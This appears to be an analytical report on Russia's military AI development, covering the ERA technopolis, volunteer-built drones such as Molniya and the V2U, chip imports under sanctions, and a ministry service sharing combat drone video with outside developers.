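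Rostec exhibited the POM-3 landmine at Army-2019. A sensor in the ground picks up footsteps, and software compares them with stored patterns. The head of the institute that makes the mine said that it can tell a soldier from a civilian such as a farmer. Visitors to the forum could see the mine and ask how it was supposed to work, but they could not check how often it would mistake a farmer carrying a heavy load for a soldier. Edmonds and colleagues were unsure what part of it counted as AI, since sea mines have long used recordings of ships in a similar way.

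A physical exhibit is still better evidence than a press release, because it shows that someone has built something, even if only a mock-up. The aircraft maker MiG said in 2019 that it was developing a range of combat drones, but by 2021 it had not shown any to the public. Outsiders would need test results or evidence from combat to learn whether an exhibited system works, and an order or a delivery to learn whether the armed forces want it.

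### Osadchuk on the decision to use weapons

On 18 August 2023 Osadchuk said that AI would never have the right to use weapons, because that decision would always belong to humans. He was answering a question on Zvezda, the ministry's television channel, about which army tasks would remain exclusively human. TASS reported that he also said AI could identify objects and advise decision-makers, and that neural networks had done very well in navigation.

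This agrees with a common view among Russian military writers. Edmonds and colleagues found that many of them wanted a human operator to stay involved in decisions, for practical and ethical reasons, although others thought full autonomy was inevitable.

But Osadchuk's rule is hard to apply to some of the weapons Russia was already developing. Once soldiers have laid a POM-3, nobody approves each explosion. Russian news reports describe a sea minefield called Surface that is supposed to recognise ships and choose its own targets. Osadchuk could argue that a human makes the decision when laying the mines. His promise would then be compatible with both weapons, but much weaker than it sounds. He did not explain how the ministry would enforce the rule.

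### ERA since 2024

By June 2024 the ministry was using ERA to find weapons it could send to the front quickly. Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov held a strategy session at the campus and inspected equipment from the "people's military-industrial complex", the small companies and volunteers who had started making equipment for the war. The exhibits included attack and reconnaissance drones, ground robots, electronic warfare systems, exoskeletons and combat gear "with AI elements", according to the Russian news report *«Время на доработку — считанные дни»* ("Time for Improvements Is a Matter of Days", 2024).

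Manturov said that requirements at the front were changing constantly and that developers had days, not months, to improve their products. Deputy Defence Minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov also attended. The report describes ERA as a "single window", one place where inventors could bring their ideas to the military. ERA's specialists were to finish the most promising designs.

This was a large change from the 2018 plan, in which each project was to start from a military need. In 2024 the developers arrived with products they had already built, and ERA's job was to select and improve them. The new role makes good use of ERA's workshops and access to the ministry but depends much less on original research at Anapa. The report does not give the number of designs that ERA finished or that the armed forces bought.

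The government has since made it cheaper for companies to work with ERA. From 1 January 2025, organisations that are official ERA participants are exempt from value-added tax and can pay lower social insurance contributions. The benefits last for ten years, according to VATupdate's *Participants of the innovation technopolis “Era” will be exempt from VAT* (2024), a partly AI-written summary of a Russian legal notice. An undated listing, spbtech.ru's *ERA Fund*, describes a venture capital fund that offers up to 200 million roubles for defence and dual-use projects, and access to ERA's laboratories and production facilities. Both schemes are based on the assumption that many of the ideas will come from outside the campus.

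Little is public about what ERA did in 2025 and 2026 beyond the tax change. It is not known how many companies claimed the exemption or which AI projects were under way. Other organisations are planning similar sites. In August 2026 CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported that the Centre for Unmanned Systems and Technologies had promised to build 100,000 square metres of technology parks within five years, where developers would work on dual-use technology. The planned investment is 25 billion roubles.

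## Whether state campuses or outside developers supply Russia's military AI

Most of the AI that researchers have traced to Russian forces in Ukraine came from companies and volunteers. The state mainly chose what worked, paid for it and arranged mass production. This is closer to the sceptics' view than to the ministry's. However, the evidence is much better for drones than for anything else, and state laboratories may be doing useful work in secret.

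### Private companies and state institutes

Bendett pointed out in 2018 that the ten-point plan gave private companies no concrete role. This was a serious gap, given how much some of them could already do.

The government has since brought companies into its AI efforts, sometimes by compulsion. Bendett's 2024 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, described the government as centralising AI development and forcing the military and civilian sectors to work together. In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of companies such as Yandex, according to CSIS. Membership gives companies a voice in policy but doesn't show that they supply the armed forces. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study of military command software,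 found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the defence ministry and Russia's big technology companies.

Sceptics also doubt that state funding produces much invention. Officials may choose projects for political reasons, and red tape, corruption and weak intellectual property rights give inventors less reason to take risks. The war has partly corrected this, because officials can't easily ignore whether a product works at the front.

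The CSIS command study's most specific criticism is of the ministry's research institutes, many of which date from Soviet times. They are good at missiles and electronic warfare equipment but lack the people, methods and speed that modern software requires. For example, before developers begin a new command system, officials collect its requirements from many offices, largely on paper questionnaires. The answers arrive late and incomplete, and nobody clearly owns the data. One earlier system for commanding troops in the field reached production by 2018 but performed badly, with unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming.

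But state institutes have produced at least one widely shared AI tool. A research centre founded by state aviation institutes built Platform-GNS, software for training neural networks to recognise objects in images. Defence companies, ministry organisations and universities get it free. CSIS lists ERA among the software's users, which is some of the best outside evidence that AI work takes place at Anapa, but also evidence that ERA depends on a tool that other institutes made.

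The Russian military's own ratings of its AI are also mixed. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, it rates its AI for images and sound at 6 to 9, meaning anything from a tested prototype to a system in use. It rates its AI for text at only 1 to 3.

Work on text seems to have advanced since then. *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (Khomyakov, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 users in over 35 central military bodies now have a reference system based on a large language model. Another 1,400 or more use a platform of AI agents, which can draft regulations and make presentations. Khomyakov was relaying a statement by Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin on a Russian military news site, so these are the ministry's own figures. They count people with access and don't show how well the tools work or who built them.

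### People and borrowed models

Russia has also lost specialists. CSIS reports that the full-scale war accelerated the departure of technical workers and pushed out foreign technology companies. The government has responded by setting a target in its national strategy for training more AI graduates. New graduates can't immediately replace experienced researchers, so for some years the losses will probably matter more than the target suggests.

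Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, make the shortage less limiting because a small team can adapt one without the staff or computers needed to create it. CSIS found that Russian developers adapt the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models for government and military use. Once a developer has downloaded a model, the foreign company that released it can't easily take it back.

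This supports the ministry's general case more than the case for a campus, because a volunteer at home can download the same model that an ERA laboratory can.

Building on open Chinese models also fits badly with technological sovereignty. In November 2025 Putin said that defence and the security services must rely only on AI developed in Russia. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that the country is exchanging one dependency for another as its developers build on these models. The most expensive part of the work on such a product took place abroad, even if the product runs on Russian computers and holds its data securely.

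### Imported chips

Chips are harder to replace than models. Russia can't buy the machines that print the most advanced chips. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, published on 26 October 2026, calls the lack of domestic hardware the industry's main obstacle. Kontur is a Ukrainian think tank that campaigns for tighter sanctions, so it has an interest in showing that Russia needs foreign chips and that too many still get through.

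CSIS reached a similar conclusion about dependence using a database of parts recovered from Russian weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence, which also wants stronger sanctions, maintains the database. From more than 5,350 parts, CSIS selected 705 that came from drones and could support AI.

| Type of part | Number | Share from companies based in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | About 57% |
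| Memory units | 122 | About 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% |

The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it is good evidence of where Russia's electronics come from, but it doesn't show how many of the drones used AI.

CSIS found that Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of these parts, while Kontur reports that 67 per cent of supplies for three Russian drone types went through China. The two figures are compatible because CSIS classified parts by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters and Kontur by trade route. For example, chips designed by an American company can reach Russia through a Chinese trader.

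Sanctions have made chips more expensive, but Russia still obtains them through smuggling. Kontur says that sanctioned electronics cost twice as much as before the war and that new technology arrives late, but it estimates that about $4 billion worth of export-controlled chips have reached Russia since 2022.

Russia.Post's *Frontline AI* gives the usual reply, that computing power matters less in military AI. It argues that Russia is competitive in this field even though it is hardly taking part in the race for supercomputers and large language models. This is plausible for a drone that has to recognise a vehicle, which is a much narrower task than answering questions on any subject. It is less convincing for command, communications and air defence, where the government wants to use AI broadly. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that the state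 armaments programme for 2027–2036, completed in late December 2025, includes AI for all three. Even a modest task needs some chip, which Russia often has to import.

Anna Nadibaidze of the University of Southern Denmark examined this problem in issue 347 of the Russian Analytical Digest (October 2026). In her article, collected in Ryzhova and Nadibaidze's *Artificial Intelligence, Technological Sovereignty, and Internet Control*, she emphasises that Russia's wish for technological independence conflicts with its reliance on foreign hardware. Unlike Kontur, she is an academic and does not work for an organisation that campaigns for sanctions.

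The shortage of chips does not favour either side in the argument about campuses. ERA and a volunteer's garage both need imported electronics.

### What the war has shown

The fullest test of the two views is the CSIS study of Russian drones by Kateryna Bondar, who also wrote the command study. CSIS had published it by 17 April 2026. Bondar used official policy documents, Russian media and leaders' statements, more than 150 Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, but no classified material. Foreign specialists on the Russian armed forces helped check the results.

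The study includes four cases, summarised below.

| Drone or company | Who developed it | The state's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronshtadt | A private company that relied on government contracts | Customer; a state aviation institute helped with AI tools | Bold plans for AI but little confirmed use; observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy by August 2025 |
| ZALA Aero | A company with civilian and military customers | Military customer | Software for civilian monitoring appears to support its military drones |
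| Molniya | Civilian engineers and volunteers | Paid for expansion; the company Sudoplatov took over mass production | About 2,200 reported launches of one version in September 2025 |
| V2U | Not publicly identified | Unknown | Probably used in combat without human control |

The Molniya drone is the sceptics' best example. People working in garages designed it as a cheap drone, soldiers found it useful, and the state then financed production. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched more than five times as many Molniyas as Lancets, ZALA Aero's much more expensive drone. The account of state financing comes from Russian military bloggers, so the amounts and terms are uncertain, but the growth in use is hard to explain without a large backer.

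Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told military correspondents that he was fully satisfied with decentralised production of drones and electronic warfare equipment, including "garage-level development and assembly". This approach differs greatly from the single-site process that the ministry planned for ERA in 2018.

The other cases don't divide clearly into state and outside developers. Kronshtadt is private, so its failure is better evidence of the risk of relying on one government customer than of how state laboratories perform. ZALA Aero has links to Kalashnikov, an arms maker in the Rostec group. CSIS attributes ZALA's success to its work in both military and civilian markets, because civilian customers supply more data and more chances to test software. The V2U may be the most advanced of the four, but its developer isn't publicly known and could be a secret state laboratory.

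Training followed the same path as Molniya. Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, grew from a small group of engineers into a network of drone schools in about 20 cities. In August 2024 the ministry set up its own centre, Rubicon, partly on that model, and brought experienced volunteer units into it. Ukrainian units soon noticed that Russian drone crews were better coordinated. By this account Rubicon is a successful state centre, but its instructors also fight, so they learn what soldiers need faster than ERA's researchers, who work at a seaside campus and have to wait for that information.

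Civilian software reached the army in a similar way. Russian troops first relied on a hiking app for maps and on Discord, a chat service for gamers, to coordinate their units. The CSIS command study describes how volunteers later developed replacements and the military added the more successful ones to its training courses. Most of these programs are not AI, but they are examples of the army getting software from outside when its own institutes were too slow.

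Outside tools can also be dangerous. In early 2025, a copy of the hiking app containing hidden spyware circulated among Russian soldiers and transmitted their locations and files. The ministry can reasonably argue that someone has to check such software before soldiers depend on it, and volunteers are poorly placed to do that for a whole army.

The study's method probably makes volunteers look somewhat more important than they are, because they discuss their work on Telegram and employees of closed institutes don't. Bondar's recommendations for American policy also include more support for companies that serve both civilian and military customers, and the Russian cases happen to suit that recommendation. Still, the pattern appears in drones, training and software, and comments by Belousov, the defense minister, also support it.

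### Has a drone chosen its own targets?

CSIS judges that Russia has probably used the V2U as a fully autonomous drone, one that selects a target without a human. Its main evidence is Ukrainian analysis of captured drones, which found that those recovered in October and November 2025 had no equipment for an operator to control them. CSIS also describes a May 2025 attack in which a group of V2Us seemed to abandon a planned mission for a new target. That example is weaker because drones recovered in June and July could still communicate, so an operator may have been involved.

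Kontur disagrees. It wrote in October 2026 that no fully autonomous Russian drones were known, and it lists the V2U among drones with only some elements of autonomy. Its caution deserves some weight because it has every reason to stress the danger of Russian AI.

A widely reported drone strike in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had picked the final target, according to a New York Times report cited in Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026). *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times (Dubow, 2026), treats the drone as the first of its kind. That claim is doubtful because CSIS had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties.

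The disagreement may be partly about what "human control" means. Somebody still launches the drone and sends it towards an area, which one analyst may count as control and another may not. Whether a person approves the particular target matters more for policy. If the investigators are right, nobody approved the target in Zaporizhzhia, contrary to Osadchuk's assurance in August 2023 that humans would always make this decision.

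On 4 September 2026 RT, a Russian state broadcaster, reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, had said Russia was ahead of Ukraine in using neural networks in drones. RT had an obvious interest in repeating this, and Beskrestnov may have wanted to alarm his own government into action. Nadibaidze told Meduza in November that Russia still trailed Ukraine in military AI, though she didn't think this made it less of a threat. Both could be right, because Beskrestnov was talking only about drones and Nadibaidze about military AI as a whole.

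### Where ERA fits

Kontur identified 106 companies and institutions in Russia's AI industry. Of these, 34 develop AI for drones, ground robots and weapons, and 12 are universities or research institutes working on military AI. Kontur mentions ERA elsewhere, among the state funds and accelerators that fund the industry, along with Skolkovo, the technology centre that Bendett cited as a warning in 2018.

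This is a surprising place for a campus with its own laboratories, but it fits ERA's turn towards outside inventors by June 2024. ERA may still do its own research, but Kontur's description suggests that ERA's value to military AI now lies at least partly in helping other developers. There is no public information on how much money has passed through ERA or who received it.

Sanctions make that role harder. The US Treasury sanctioned ERA on 15 April 2021, accusing it of supporting Russian military intelligence's cyber units. In July 2021, the Commerce Department added ERA to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Both measures came before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence has also listed ERA as an accomplice in Russian aggression, according to OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists, but the entry is undated.

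The listings bar Americans from dealing with ERA and make it harder for the campus to buy foreign equipment openly. A small company that works with ERA may face no restrictions itself. Kontur found that 38 of the 106 organisations were under no sanctions anywhere, including 15 developers of AI for drones, robots and weapons. Its totals for individual countries vary slightly within the publication, so these figures are best treated as approximate, but they suggest that governments have sanctioned well-known state bodies faster than new private developers.

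### Sharing combat video

On 17 December 2025 Belousov told the ministry's annual board meeting that AI needed "particular attention". He wanted it to make operations more effective and help commanders at all levels make decisions. *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025), from the state news agency TASS, reports him saying that deliveries of drones with AI elements had begun that year and would increase exponentially in 2026. He gave no starting figure, so outsiders can't tell how many drones that would be.

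Developers would need a lot of data to make such drones, and the ministry began collecting it in 2025. Belousov ordered a central database of the damage done by drones, and staff began linking video to the records of individual operators. According to the CSIS command study, the same material will probably be used to train soldiers, study tactics and develop AI.

In October 2026 the ministry announced a service that shares some of this video with outside developers. Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper, reported on 12 October that more than 40 organisations had joined. They get access to recordings of drones in use and a common system for classifying what appears in them. The developers train their models on the recordings and upload the results. Once the ministry has checked that the results are complete and in the right format, they can be used for further training.

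The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta added that the military can use the uploaded results to train its own neural networks, and predicted that new drones would leave the factory already "intelligent". Both newspapers relied on the ministry's announcement, so they count as one source. Neither names the 40 organisations or a product improved by the service.

ERA brings researchers to a campus, so its space limits how many can take part. The service instead lets people stay where they already work and sends them data they couldn't get on their own. Several companies can try the same problem, and the ministry can compare their results. The disadvantage is security, because more than 40 organisations now have access to secret video. The ministry says it protects the service with modern encryption and identity checks.

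The state still organises this research, which partly supports the ministry's original argument. The ministry decides who gets the data, sets the common format and receives the results, but it does not need a technopolis to do so.

Shcherbinin took the same approach in November 2026. According to Khomyakov, Shcherbinin said that the ministry supports digital tools that organisations, civilians and soldiers develop independently, as long as the tools work together and meet its security requirements. By then, all six groupings of Russian forces were using Svod, the ministry's own system for giving troops a shared picture of the battlefield, and soldiers could report problems directly to its developers.
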